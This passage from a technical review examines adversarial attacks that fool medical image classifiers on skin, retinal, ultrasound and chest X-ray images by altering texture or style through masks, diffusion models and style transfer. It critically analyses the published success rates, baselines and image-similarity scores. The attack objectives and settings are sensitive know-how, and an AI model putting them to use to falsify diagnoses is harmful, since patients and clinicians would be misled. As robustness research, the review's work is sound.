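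Whether training pushes $T$ to hide a nodule depends on how the two image collections differ. *Deep learned tissue “fingerprints” classify breast cancers by ER/PR/Her2 status* trained CycleGAN on tissue slides stained by two laboratories, then used it to give each of 13,415 tissue samples two virtual stains. The collections differed mainly in staining, so CycleGAN mainly had to translate the stain. If one collection held X-rays with pneumonia and the other held healthy ones, the discriminator would reward $T$ for removing the pneumonia, a risk that tAdv's nearest-image rule shares.

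Gu and colleagues report in their abstract that their attack outperformed other state-of-the-art attacks on both types of image. The abstract gives no success rates or image-quality scores and mentions no review by clinicians. It supports the claim that changing texture, combined with an adversarial objective, can mislead diagnostic classifiers, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### LatAtk: disturbing a lesion while keeping its texture

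The texture term in *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) penalises any departure from the image's original texture, whereas a style loss moves the image towards a new one. The attack searches for a perturbation that changes the diagnosis while preserving the texture.

LatAtk first marks the lesion with a U-Net, the type of segmentation network that the CT attack targeted. A generator then produces a disturbance, and the attack adds it only inside the marked area. The generator trains for 50 passes through the data against a surrogate classifier, and afterwards needs a single pass to attack a new image. It minimises

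$$L = -L_{adv} - \lambda_{CAM} L_{CAM} + \lambda_{LBP} L_{LBP} .$$

$L_{adv}$ is the surrogate's ordinary training loss for the correct diagnosis, so the minus sign rewards errors. $L_{CAM}$ measures how far the attack has shifted the surrogate's class activation map, which estimates how much each part of the image contributes to the correct answer. Different classifiers tend to rely on similar parts of an image, so disturbing this map should help the attack transfer to other classifiers. $L_{LBP}$ is the texture term. Li and colleagues began with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, varied them one at a time, and ended with 1 for the activation term and 0.5 for the texture term.

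#### What the texture term measures

Local binary patterns (LBP) describe texture by comparing each pixel with its eight neighbours. A neighbour scores 1 if it is at least as bright as the centre and 0 if it is darker. The eight scores form a binary number between 0 and 255.

If a centre pixel is 50 and its neighbours are 60, 55, 40, 45, 50, 70, 30 and 48, the scores are 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The scores are weighted 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, so the code is 1 + 2 + 16 + 32 = 51. Brightening all nine pixels by 10 or doubling every difference from the centre leaves the code at 51. Lowering the fifth neighbour from 50 to 49 changes the code to 35.

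The texture term therefore penalises even small reversals of brightness between neighbouring pixels, but not larger changes that keep their order. An attack could darken a whole mole evenly, or increase its contrast, without penalty. LatAtk also computes the codes from greyscale images, which discards some of the colour that a dermatologist would use.

The squared difference between codes weights the neighbours arbitrarily. Raising the last neighbour from 48 to 50 adds 128 to the code, for a penalty of 16,384 (128²). Lowering the first from 60 to 49 is a larger change in brightness, but it subtracts only 1, for a penalty of 1. The codes also change in jumps, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere and the term would normally have no effect on gradient descent. Li and colleagues describe no smooth substitute, though their experiments suggest that the term does have an effect.

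#### Success on skin and retinal images

Li and colleagues tested LatAtk on HAM10000, which has more than 10,000 dermoscopy images in seven categories, and on APTOS 2019, which has 3,662 retinal photographs graded for diabetic retinopathy on a five-step scale. The classifiers were VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet and Inception_V3, all with ImageNet weights and a new final layer. Each attack used one network as the surrogate and either another network or an ensemble as the target, which makes sixteen pairings per task. Averaging the published success rates over these pairings gives the following.

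| Task | LatAtk | Best of six other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, seven categories | 54.8% | 38.5% (VMI-FGSM) |
| Skin, two categories | 37.4% | 35.9% (SMIA) |
| Retina, five grades | 90.3% | 83.4% (SMIA) |
| Retina, two categories | 89.0% | 82.1% (Carlini–Wagner) |

LatAtk has the best average in every row, but it leads by only 1.5 points on the two-category skin task. This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' conclusion that LatAtk's success rates are generally 20% to 40% higher than those of other methods in both types of task.

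Success rates depend more on the images than on the attack. Even FGSM, the one-step method, had an average success rate of 80% on the five retinal grades but only 18% on the seven skin categories. A success rate near 90% on the retinal images is also less remarkable than it sounds, because a classifier that always answered "severe" would be wrong on 95% of the 366 test images, of which 17 show severe retinopathy.

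The definition of success inflates the figures somewhat. Li and colleagues require the surrogate to have classified the original image correctly, but they do not require this of the target, so an image the target already misclassified can count as a successful attack. The four classifiers misclassified between 13% and 18% of unaltered retinal images.

VMI-FGSM, the strongest competing attack on the seven skin categories, also has suspicious results. It uses the surrogate's gradients, so its success rate should vary with the surrogate. Yet its published rate is the same for all three surrogates, at 57.81% against ResNet50 and 41.34% against DenseNet. Three different surrogates would be very unlikely to produce rates identical to two decimal places. If these entries are wrong, LatAtk's 16-point lead in the first row has no reliable baseline.

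#### How visible the changes are

How well LatAtk hides its changes is hard to judge because the paper gives two limits for their size, 0.01 in the training settings and 0.1 in the description of the comparisons. If 1 is the full range of brightness, these are roughly 3 and 25 levels out of 255. Changes at the lower limit would be hard to see, but the higher limit is close to the level at which Curl and colleagues found changes clearly visible.

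Li and colleagues also tested the method without the mask and without the texture term. Each removal lowered both the attack's success and the altered images' SSIM, a similarity score based on local brightness, contrast and structure that reaches 1 for identical images. The drop in success without the texture term is surprising, since a constraint usually makes an attack weaker. The paper presents these results only in a chart and does not test an explanation.

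A high SSIM means less here than it would if the changes were spread over the whole image. If the lesion covers a tenth of the image and scores 0.5, and the rest is unchanged and scores 1, the average is 0.95. The mask confines the changes to the region clinicians use for diagnosis, and no clinician examined the results.

Li and colleagues do not make clear how they produced the mask for the retinal images. They trained the U-Net on outlines of skin lesions and report no equivalent training for the retina, where the signs of diabetic retinopathy can be small and scattered. In their summary of the algorithm, the mask instead comes from the classifier's attention, which could select quite different parts of a retinal photograph than the U-Net would.

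### Prompt2Perturb on breast ultrasound

Medghalchi, Heidari and colleagues used a diffusion model to attack breast ultrasound classifiers in *Prompt2Perturb (P2P)*, presented at CVPR in 2025. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to training images, and generates new images by removing noise. The team used Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the image called a latent and uses a text prompt to guide its predictions.

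The attack encodes the original image as a latent $z_0$ and mixes in a little random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon .$$

$\bar\alpha_t$ starts close to 1 and falls as the timestep $t$ and the amount of noise increase. The diffusion model predicts the noise as $\hat\varepsilon$, guided by the prompt "ultrasound image of benign tumor in breast" or its equivalent for the other classes. The attack removes the predicted noise, decodes the result into an image and passes it to the target classifier. It then adjusts the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into numbers, and repeats the process for 500 iterations. The diffusion model and the classifier stay fixed.

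Subtracting the predicted noise gives a new latent $\hat z_0$, which differs from the original by

$$\hat z_0 - z_0 = \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\,(\varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon) .$$

A perfect noise prediction would return the original latent, so the attack works by making the model predict the noise slightly wrongly. According to the equation, the latent moves by about a fifth of the prediction error at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.96$ and would move by the whole error at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$.

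#### What replaces the content and style losses

The objective rewards classification errors and penalises the squared difference between $\varepsilon$ and $\hat\varepsilon$. By the equation above, that difference is proportional to the squared change in the latent at any given noise level, so the penalty acts as a content loss on the latent. The attack also chooses the version with the smallest pixel difference from the original. The printed algorithm does not check that this version fools the classifier. This is probably an omission, because the high success rates suggest that the actual program does.

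The attack uses no style image or style loss. Instead, the classifier loss selects among the kinds of texture that the diffusion model learned to produce in training. Medghalchi and colleagues use only the first 50 timesteps, which they associate with edges, texture and fine structure. They compare the result to the way an ultrasound image varies with the frequency and angle of the probe. In this respect the attack somewhat resembles style transfer, but they do not measure whether the changes are in texture.

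In an ablation, removing the penalty on the noise prediction lowered success only from 97% to 96% and SSIM from 0.81 to 0.80, though one example image developed streaks that could hide fine detail. The effect may be small because the classification term has by far the larger weight. The amount of noise mattered more. Using 20 timesteps instead of 50 reduced success to 83%, while using 100 kept it at 97% but increased the time per image from 178 to 280 seconds. Starting with a lightly noised original and choosing the closest result seems to account for most of the preservation of content.

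#### Success rates and image scores

Medghalchi and colleagues used three public datasets and attacked only images that the classifier had labelled correctly. BUSI has 780 images of normal breasts and of benign and malignant tumours. BUS-BRA has 1,875 images of biopsy-confirmed tumours, and UDIAT has 163 images of lesions. The table compares P2P with PGD and with Diff-PGD, which runs PGD through a diffusion model.

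| Dataset | Classifier | PGD | Diff-PGD | P2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUSI | DenseNet121 | 57% | 100% | 98% |
| BUSI | ResNet34 | 55% | 100% | 97% |
| BUSI | SqueezeNet1.1 | 33% | 74% | 96% |
| BUS-BRA | DenseNet121 | 43% | 100% | 94% |
| BUS-BRA | ResNet34 | 31% | 100% | 93% |
| BUS-BRA | SqueezeNet1.1 | 43% | 75% | 74% |
| UDIAT | DenseNet121 | 17% | 100% | 86% |
| UDIAT | ResNet34 | 23% | 100% | 97% |
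| UDIAT | SqueezeNet1.1 | 16% | 77% | 76% |

Diff-PGD succeeded more often than P2P in eight of the nine rows, so the argument for P2P depends on how its images look. P2P scored between 0.08 and 0.15 on LPIPS, while Diff-PGD scored between 0.12 and 0.31. LPIPS compares two images through deep network features and is 0 for identical images. P2P also had the lowest Fréchet inception distance (FID) in every row. FID compares the features of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike.

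The PGD results suggest that the baseline did not work properly. PGD had full access to the classifier and 200 steps, so it should rarely fail as often as it did. Its image scores are also contradictory. On UDIAT with DenseNet121, its SSIM of 0.11 would mean that hardly any structure survived, while its LPIPS of 0.07 would mean that the images are nearly identical.

Some of these averages may count failed attacks as zeros. A zero would lower both SSIM, where it means no similarity, and LPIPS, where it means a perfect match. Across the tables, SSIM does tend to fall when the success rate falls. But Medghalchi and colleagues say the scores cover only successful attacks, and two entries don't fit the idea that failures were counted as zeros, so the cause remains unclear. For now, the scores from rows with high success rates are more trustworthy.

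The paper describes its images as more clinically natural than those of earlier attacks but reports no assessment by clinicians. The prompt names the diagnosis, and the attack changes how the model processes that prompt. A benign lesion could therefore gain the ragged outline or shadowing of a malignant one, and similarity scores averaged over the whole image might barely change.

### A text-guided attack on chest X-rays

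Pal and colleagues applied a similar design to chest X-rays. They inserted a learnable placeholder into the prompt "chest X-ray image of … pathology", trained the text encoder, and left Stable Diffusion and the classifier unchanged. The attack adds noise to the latent and removes it as P2P does. They tested it on two classification tasks, detecting atelectasis and assessing fifteen diseases at once, and used a different objective for each.

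For atelectasis, the attack minimises the classification loss for the opposite answer, with no term to preserve content. Among the versions that fool the classifier, it then picks the one with the smallest squared pixel difference from the original.

The fifteen-disease objective adds a perceptual loss, which compares the altered image with the original at several layers of VGG-19 and is similar to the content loss of Gatys and colleagues. The attack combines this with a classifier loss and lacks only a style loss, so it is closer to the direct design than the other attacks are. The classification loss is untargeted, and an attack counts as successful if the classifier misses every disease that was present. As printed, the classification loss also rewards false alarms for absent diseases, which the success criterion does not count.

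#### What the AUROC scores show

Pal and colleagues compared their text-guided attack with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change to the image that flips the classifier's prediction. The table gives the AUROC on unaltered images, under the most damaging of those three, and under the text-guided attack.

| Task | Classifier | Unaltered | Strongest pixel attack | Text-guided attack |
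|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | DenseNet | 0.793 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
| Atelectasis | ResNet | 0.756 | 0.689 | 0.565 |
| Atelectasis | EfficientNet | 0.678 | 0.534 | 0.403 |
| Fifteen diseases | DenseNet | 0.832 | 0.523 | 0.488 |
| Fifteen diseases | ResNet | 0.781 | 0.503 | 0.453 |
| Fifteen diseases | EfficientNet | 0.799 | 0.496 | 0.444 |

The text-guided attack did the most damage in every row. Its advantage is clear for atelectasis with ResNet and EfficientNet. On the fifteen diseases, the pixel attacks had already reduced the classifiers to about the level of guessing, and the gap between those attacks and the text-guided one is 0.035 to 0.052. It is hard to say how much of that gap could be due to chance, because the paper doesn't give the dataset, test-set size or confidence intervals for these experiments.

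Pal and colleagues report no attack success rate, and readers can't derive one from the AUROC. They write that they kept the successful images for evaluation. In the atelectasis task, an attack succeeds when a diseased image scores below 0.5 or a healthy one scores above it. If the evaluation used only successful images, the AUROC would be 0, because every healthy image would score higher than every diseased one. The reported values of 0.389 to 0.565 must therefore include failed attacks or come from an evaluation that differed in some other way from the attack.

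The example images show that an attack can change a classifier's output from one disease to another, from a disease to no finding, or from no finding to a disease. After the attack, an X-ray labelled as pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung, was classified as emphysema, and one labelled as infiltration was classified as "No Finding". Three X-rays with no finding were classified as consolidation, effusion and an enlarged heart.

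#### Image quality and the clinician's reading

The text-guided images scored best on all three similarity measures, with an SSIM of 0.908, an LPIPS of 0.167 and an FID of 51.2. The Carlini–Wagner images came next, at 0.849, 0.240 and 62.6. The FGSM images had an SSIM of only 0.516 and obvious noise. The paper does not state the bounds for FGSM and PGD, and the comparison depends partly on them, because a smaller bound would have made those images look better and probably weakened the attacks.

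Pal and colleagues attribute the realism of the altered image to the diffusion model, which they say keeps the image close to the distribution of real radiographs. This is doubtful, because they describe no extra training of Stable Diffusion on X-rays, and the model learned mainly from other kinds of pictures. The altered image probably resembles the original because the attack reconstructs it from the original's latent.

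This study is the only one of the four known to have asked whether the diagnosis survived. A clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images and 73.8% of the multi-disease ones. The first figure is strong support for the claim that the attack fools the classifier without changing the visible disease. The second means that the reading changed for about one image in four, and in those cases the classifier may have been responding partly to a real change in the picture. The multi-disease attack had the VGG-19 perceptual loss and the atelectasis attack did not, so a content loss evidently doesn't guarantee a stable diagnosis. (It also had the harder job of hiding every disease at once, which may have required larger changes.)

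Pal and colleagues describe the clinical assessment as initial and recommend repeating it with several radiologists and a formal measure of agreement. Without a second reading of the unaltered X-rays, we also can't tell how often the clinician would have judged the same image differently.

Neither diffusion study reports a decoder-only control like the one Xu and colleagues used, so some of the wrong diagnoses could result from Stable Diffusion losing detail when it compresses the image.

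### Comparing the four attacks

| Study | Design | Role of texture | Data | Target classifier | Access | Success rate | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | CycleGAN with AdvGAN | Changed deliberately | Chest X-rays, melanoma dermoscopy | Not named in abstract | Not stated in abstract | No figure in abstract | No figure in abstract |
| Li and colleagues (LatAtk) | Generated disturbance inside a lesion mask | Preserved by an LBP term | HAM10000, APTOS 2019 | VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet, Inception_V3 | Surrogate only | 43–86% (skin, seven categories); 78–94% (retina, five grades) | SSIM in a chart only |
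| Medghalchi and colleagues (P2P) | Diffusion, text encoder adjusted for each image | Changed indirectly | BUSI, BUS-BRA, UDIAT | DenseNet121, ResNet34, SqueezeNet1.1 | White-box | 74–98% | SSIM 0.49–0.85; LPIPS 0.08–0.15; FID 20.3–58.6 |
| Pal and colleagues | Diffusion with a learned prompt | Changed indirectly; VGG-19 loss in the multi-disease task | Chest X-rays, dataset not named | DenseNet, ResNet, EfficientNet | White-box | None; AUROC 0.39–0.56 (atelectasis), 0.44–0.49 (fifteen diseases) | SSIM 0.908; LPIPS 0.167; FID 51.2 |

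The success rates for LatAtk and P2P are not comparable. LatAtk was tested on a network whose gradients it had never used, which is much harder than attacking with full access, as P2P did. But LatAtk's figures may include images that the target had already misclassified, while P2P's include only images that the classifier initially got right. LatAtk's skin and retinal results also involve different numbers of categories, so the gap between them doesn't show which kind of classifier is more robust.

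The AUROC figures can't be compared directly with either of the other two measures. The image scores are also hard to compare across rows, because FID depends on which images are used and how many, and Pal and colleagues average their scores over both tasks. Comparing attacks within a single study is safer, provided the baselines worked.

None of these studies shows how much of the attacks' effect comes from changing texture. Measuring this would require varying only the texture change. LatAtk's ablation comes closest, and in it the attack succeeded more often when it preserved the original texture.

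## Why a change of texture changes the classifier's answer

A classifier may give a restyled image a different diagnosis because it relies on texture more than people do, because its training images linked a particular scanner or stain to a particular disease, or because it still uses features learned from everyday photographs. All three could be true of the same classifier. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that weren't designed to explain style attacks.

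### Texture and shape

The idea that classifiers depend on texture comes largely from an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They used style transfer to make pictures with conflicting cues, such as the shape of an aeroplane with the texture of a clock, and asked people and ImageNet networks what each picture showed. People tended to name the shape and the networks the texture. Later studies still use the measure from this experiment, the shape bias:

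$$B_{shape} = \frac{N_{shape}}{N_{shape} + N_{texture}} ,$$

where $N_{shape}$ and $N_{texture}$ count the pictures that the network assigned to the class of the shape and to that of the texture.

The formula leaves out every picture that received a third answer, and *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports that these are a large proportion. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) gives enough figures to calculate the effect of leaving them out. It repeated the test on a ResNet-50 with the original pictures, then with the texture removed from the background, then with the masked object also reduced in size. The last three columns below are calculated from the network's shape bias and the share of pictures that received one of the other two answers.

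| Pictures | Shape bias | Named the shape | Named the texture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| Background masked | 66.3% | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| Masked and resized to 25% | 89.1% | 38% | 5% | 57% |

Masking the background was enough to turn a texture bias into a shape bias. In the original pictures, the texture fills the whole frame, so it takes up far more of the network's input than the object does. The last row shows another problem with the measure. The shape bias rose to 89.1% because the network recognised almost no textures, even though it also recognised fewer shapes than before.

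*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the texture in these pictures carries colour and small pieces of outline with it. It also suspects that the human participants leaned towards shape because they answered by clicking on icons. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) likewise shows examples in which the supposed texture contains visible contours of the object it came from. Geirhos and colleagues had run a control without style transfer, filling silhouettes with texture, and there the networks' texture bias was weaker. (They considered those results much harder to interpret, because the silhouettes don't separate texture from shape cleanly.)

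The 2025 paper suppressed shape, texture and colour separately, instead of making them compete, and measured how much performance fell. It concludes that ImageNet networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning small contours and parts, and that medical models rely on colour. Training can also change which cues a network uses. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) argues that a training schedule modelled on how children's sight develops makes networks rely more on shape, though it uses the same shape-bias formula and so inherits some of its weaknesses.

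The disagreement matters a lot for explaining the attack, because a "texture" attack on a skin classifier may work mostly through colour, while an attack on a greyscale X-ray can't. It matters little to an attacker, since style transfer changes colour and small contours as well as texture.

In medical images, texture can be evidence of disease, so a classifier that relies on it more than people do is not necessarily making an error. The cue-conflict results give some reason to expect medical classifiers to respond to restyling, but they can't show that a particular response is wrong.

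### Scanner, site and stain

Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest X-rays to train a classifier. Hospital A's scanner produces grainier images, and 900 of its X-rays show pneumonia, compared with 100 of hospital B's. A classifier that labeled every grainier image as pneumonia and every other image as healthy would be right 90% of the time. Giving a healthy X-ray from hospital B the grain of hospital A would then change the classifier's answer to pneumonia, although nothing in the lungs had changed.

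If the classifier uses a hospital's image style as a shortcut, its errors should follow the hospitals' disease rates. The style of hospital A, where pneumonia is more common, would push predictions towards pneumonia, and hospital B's style would push them towards normal. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if the classifier were merely bad at handling unfamiliar images. Retraining on data in which both hospitals have the same rate of pneumonia should also remove a shortcut, but would probably do much less to fix a general weakness.

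In *Strategies for Training Stain Invariant CNNs*, Lampert, Forestier and colleagues (2018) show how badly a network can fail when only the appearance of the tissue changes. They trained a U-Net to outline glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units, on slides from four patients, all stained with periodic acid–Schiff (PAS). They then tested it on slides with five different stains from four other patients. The F1 score combines missed glomeruli and false detections into one number, where 1 is perfect.

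| Stain of the test slides | F1, trained in colour | F1, trained in greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| PAS | 0.901 | 0.899 |
| Jones H&E | 0.031 | 0.599 |
| Sirius Red | 0.015 | 0.301 |
| CD34 | 0.011 | 0.596 |
| CD68 | 0.000 | 0.030 |

Pathologists can find glomeruli in all five stains because the overall structure is the same. The colour network found almost none outside PAS. Discarding colour did not reduce performance on PAS and restored much of it on three of the other stains, so the network had evidently relied on particular colours when it didn't need to. Lampert and colleagues expected this, since colour varies so little among slides with the same stain that a network can safely rely on it.

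This is strong evidence that networks are sensitive to stain, but not that they use it as a shortcut. Every training slide had the same stain, so the network could not have used the stain to identify which areas contained glomeruli. The network also drew outlines rather than making a diagnosis. Replacing the stain is a far larger change than moving a slide between two laboratories that use the same one, although Lampert and colleagues note that differences between laboratories already cause known problems. Shifts in brightness alone made Zhang and colleagues' colorectal classifier less reliable, which suggests that smaller changes matter too. The shortcut explanation is plausible, and the experiment with balanced hospitals would test it much more directly.

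### Features inherited from ImageNet

Many medical classifiers start from ImageNet weights, and fine-tuning may leave much of the network almost unchanged. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) reasoned that such a classifier should react similarly to photographs and medical images, so an attacker could prepare an attack using photographs alone.

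A universal perturbation is a single faint pattern meant to change a classifier's answer on as many images as possible. To build one for each medical classifier, an algorithm worked through 100,000 ImageNet photographs, using the classifier's gradients to adjust the pattern. With Inception V3 as the classifier, adding the finished pattern to medical images that weren't used to make it changed about 80% of the answers on photographs of skin lesions, about 50% on chest X-rays and 40–60% on cross-sectional scans of the retina (OCT). Patterns made from a second photograph collection, Open Images, did about as well, so the attack doesn't depend on the particular photographs that the network saw in pretraining.

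Minagi and colleagues then trained the same architecture from random weights, without ImageNet pretraining, and attacked it with patterns twice as large. The table shows the share of answers that changed.

| Source of the pattern | Skin | OCT | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical training images | 92.7% | 74.5% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet photographs | 50.0% | 75.3% | 22.2% |
| Random noise | 7.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% |

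The skin results fit the inheritance explanation well. Without pretraining, patterns from medical images still worked almost every time, while those from photographs lost much of their effect. The OCT results don't fit, because patterns from photographs worked as well as those from medical scans even though the classifier had never been trained on photographs.

In the X-ray results, the classifier trained from scratch seems to have been harder to fool in general than the pretrained one. The effect of the ImageNet pattern fell from about 50% to 22.2%. Patterns made from X-rays had fooled the pretrained classifier almost every time, and their effect fell to 45.9%. Because both kinds of pattern lost roughly half their effect, the drop for the ImageNet pattern doesn't show that training from scratch removed a special weakness to photographs.

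Features inherited from ImageNet pretraining may also help a style attack that measures texture with an ImageNet-trained VGG-19, because the medical classifier may respond to some of the same patterns. tAdv's transfer rates are consistent with this, but they come from everyday photographs. A direct test would be to run the same style attack against two medical classifiers that differ only in whether they started from ImageNet weights or random weights.

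### Whether stylisation alone is enough

The cue-conflict pictures are a kind of style attack, although nobody used a classifier loss to optimise them to fool a network. The ResNet-50 assigned 52% of them to the class of the style image.

*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Arbitrary Style Transfer* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a clearer measurement because it tests the same images before and after stylisation. Ge and colleagues passed 1,000 photographs through a fast style network with randomly chosen styles, and average accuracy across six ImageNet classifiers fell from 91.45% to 30.52%. One Inception-ResNet fell from 100% to 49.7%, while a ResNet-50 fell from 83.3% to 11.6%. They then retrained the style network to produce images that classifiers still labelled correctly, whereas an attacker would train it to cause errors. Average accuracy rose to 50.55%,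 so the classifiers still mislabelled about half the images even when the style network was trained to avoid errors.

Moreno-Vera, Medina and Poco (2023), in *WSAM*, tested how much the choice of style matters by applying 20,000 random styles to 100 test images from STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Some styles drastically reduced the accuracy of a network trained without stylised images, while others had no effect or improved it. The paper shows this in a chart and gives no figure for the worst styles. A network trained with stylised images stayed accurate across the range of styles.

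WSAM maps which regions of an image influence the classifier under different styles. Moreno-Vera and colleagues found that these regions moved when the style changed, but stayed fairly constant in networks trained on stylised images. This suggests that an unfamiliar style can make the classifier rely on the wrong part of the image, as well as change the features it detects there.

Style augmentation has been described as an "adversarial attacker", which is true only in a loose sense, because the styles are random and some do no harm. It would become a deliberate attack if someone kept only the styles that caused errors.

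Stylisation alone can clearly cause errors on everyday photographs. For medical images, the best measurement comes from the stain study, in which the network failed almost completely. Neither result can be used to predict how often a realistic change of scanner would cause a wrong diagnosis. Random artistic styles alter an image much more than such a change would, and Ge and colleagues did not check whether people could still recognise their stylised photographs.

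### Pretraining, training data and transfer

If two classifiers share features, an image made to fool one should often fool the other. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested this on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope slides of lymph nodes, using the bounded-noise attacks FGSM and PGD rather than style transfer. They assumed an attacker who cannot query the target classifier and has to prepare the attack on a surrogate.

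The networks were Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, and their training started from ImageNet weights in some cases and random weights in others. The change was limited to 1% of the brightness range, about 2.5 levels out of 255, because larger changes became noticeable on X-rays. The table gives the target network's average AUROC.

| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
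| No attack, pretrained | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, random start | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, both pretrained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same architecture, both random start | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Different architectures, both pretrained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different architectures, both random start | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

An AUROC of 0.00 on the retinal photographs means the classifier ranked nearly every healthy eye as more diseased than every diseased one. The attacker did this without access to the classifier's weights. The same noise, shuffled to random positions, hardly harmed the classifiers, so the damage came from the noise's arrangement rather than its size.

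The danger comes from what the two networks have in common, not simply from pretraining. When the surrogate had started from random weights, the pretrained retinal classifier's performance fell only to 0.80. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks are similar because they start from identical weights and retain features learned from ImageNet. Identical starting weights can't explain the result for different architectures, so the retained features probably play a part.

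On the lymph node slides, transfer was instead stronger between networks that started from random weights. Bortsova and colleagues note that pretraining did not improve accuracy there and propose that transfer rises with the benefit of pretraining. The gains in AUROC were 0.08 for the retina, 0.03 for X-rays and zero for lymph nodes, which matches the order of the effects. With only three tasks, the match could easily be a coincidence.

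Attacks were also weaker when the surrogate and the target were trained on different images. Using randomly initialized networks with the same architecture, Bortsova and colleagues trained the surrogate either on the target's training images or on a separate half of the dataset. With separate images, the attacked classifier's AUROC rose from 0.44 to 0.56 for the retina, from 0.48 to 0.56 for X-rays and from 0.41 to 0.67 for lymph nodes. Studies that train both networks on the same images therefore overstate what an outsider could do to a hospital with private data.

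Private data gives less protection to a small pretrained classifier. In a further test, the target was trained on a tenth of one half of the dataset and the surrogate on all of the other half. The attack still lowered the pretrained retinal classifier's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.13. The randomly initialized version barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.60, but a classifier with an AUROC of 0.61 would be of little use in a clinic even without an attack.

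### Stylised copies that improve transfer

Ge and colleagues' attack, the Style Transfer Method, adds bounded noise to the original photograph. Stylised copies only help the attacker choose the noise, so the final image isn't itself stylised.

At each of ten steps, the attack makes 20 copies of the current image in random styles. It mixes each copy in equal parts with the original photograph and adds a little random noise. It computes the surrogate's gradient on each mixture, averages the 20 gradients and combines the result with the direction of earlier steps. It then changes each pixel by 1.6 brightness levels, keeping the total change to at most 16 levels out of 255.

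Averaging favours changes that work under many styles. Suppose four copies of an image, each in a different style, give gradients of 3, 2, 4 and 3 at one pixel, and of 5, −6, 4 and −3 at another. The first pixel averages 3, so the attack brightens it. The second averages 0 because its best direction depends on the style, so the attack doesn't change it in that step. A direction that works across 20 styles is less likely to depend on a quirk of the surrogate, so it has a better chance of working on other models.

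Ge and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time. They generated all the images using an Inception-v3 and tested them on an ordinary Inception-v4 and an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet. The middle column repeats the accuracy test above, here to measure how well the copies keep their labels.

| Copies used for the gradients | Accuracy on the copies | Success on Inception-v4 | Success on the defended network |
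|---|---|---|---|
| Not stylised | 91.45% | 49.7% | 10.9% |
| Stylised | 30.52% | 57.8% | 18.8% |
| Stylised by the retrained network | 50.55% | 71.9% | 26.0% |
| Retrained, then mixed with the original | 81.57% | 90.8% | 46.3% |

Stylisation alone helped a little. The larger gains came from making the copies easier to recognise, because a surrogate that already misclassifies a copy is a poor guide to which changes would cause a misclassification. Some of the last gain may come from the mixing itself, since an earlier attack, Admix, mixes in photographs of other classes instead of stylised copies and reached a 78.6% success rate on the same Inception-v4.

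The Style Transfer Method's advantage over the strongest competing attack, which varies the image's frequencies, is also uneven. With Inception-v4 or ResNet-101 as the surrogate, the two attacks were within one percentage point of each other on every ordinary network. The Style Transfer Method did better against adversarially trained networks, by about 10 to 12 points when the surrogate was Inception-v3. There is good evidence that varied styles help an attacker against these networks, but all of it comes from everyday photographs.

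### Why style attacks overfit their surrogate

Attacks whose final image is stylised often transfer less well to other classifiers. In *STAR* (Financial Cryptography 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They argue that the optimisation finds a texture that exploits biases specific to the surrogate, which another classifier doesn't have.

An altered image is more likely to fool other classifiers if it lies in a flat region of the surrogate's loss than in a sharp one. Suppose the surrogate scores the wrong answer 5 points above the correct one for one altered image, but a tiny change to the image puts the wrong answer 1 point below. For a second image, the wrong answer leads by only 2 points, but it still leads by 1 after a similar change. The first image fools the surrogate more convincingly, but the second is more likely to transfer to another classifier, because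 that classifier's slightly different boundary has much the same effect as the tiny change.

STAR looks for images of the second kind. It uses a content loss, a style loss, a smoothness loss and a loss that preserves edges, all of which it takes from an earlier style attack called AdvST. Before each update, it searches for the small disturbance that would do most to spoil the attack, then adjusts the image so that it would succeed in spite of that disturbance. (The printed equations appear to have the sign of the classifier loss the wrong way round, as in the conference version of *Adversarial Camouflage*.)

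The table shows success rates on ImageNet photographs for images made on a ResNet-50.

| Classifier attacked | AdvST | STAR |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 97% | 100% |
| Inception-v3 | 46% | 84% |
| DenseNet-201 | 48% | 91% |
| VGG-19 | 65% | 97% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 82% | 99% |
| AlexNet | 89% | 100% |

AdvST loses about half its success on Inception-v3 and DenseNet-201, which fits the overfitting argument. It loses far less on AlexNet and MobileNet-v2, so some of the variation must come from how easily each target is fooled. The result for VGG-19, which also serves as the feature extractor, is in between. Using the same network as the target and for the style loss may help the attack, but these figures don't isolate that effect.

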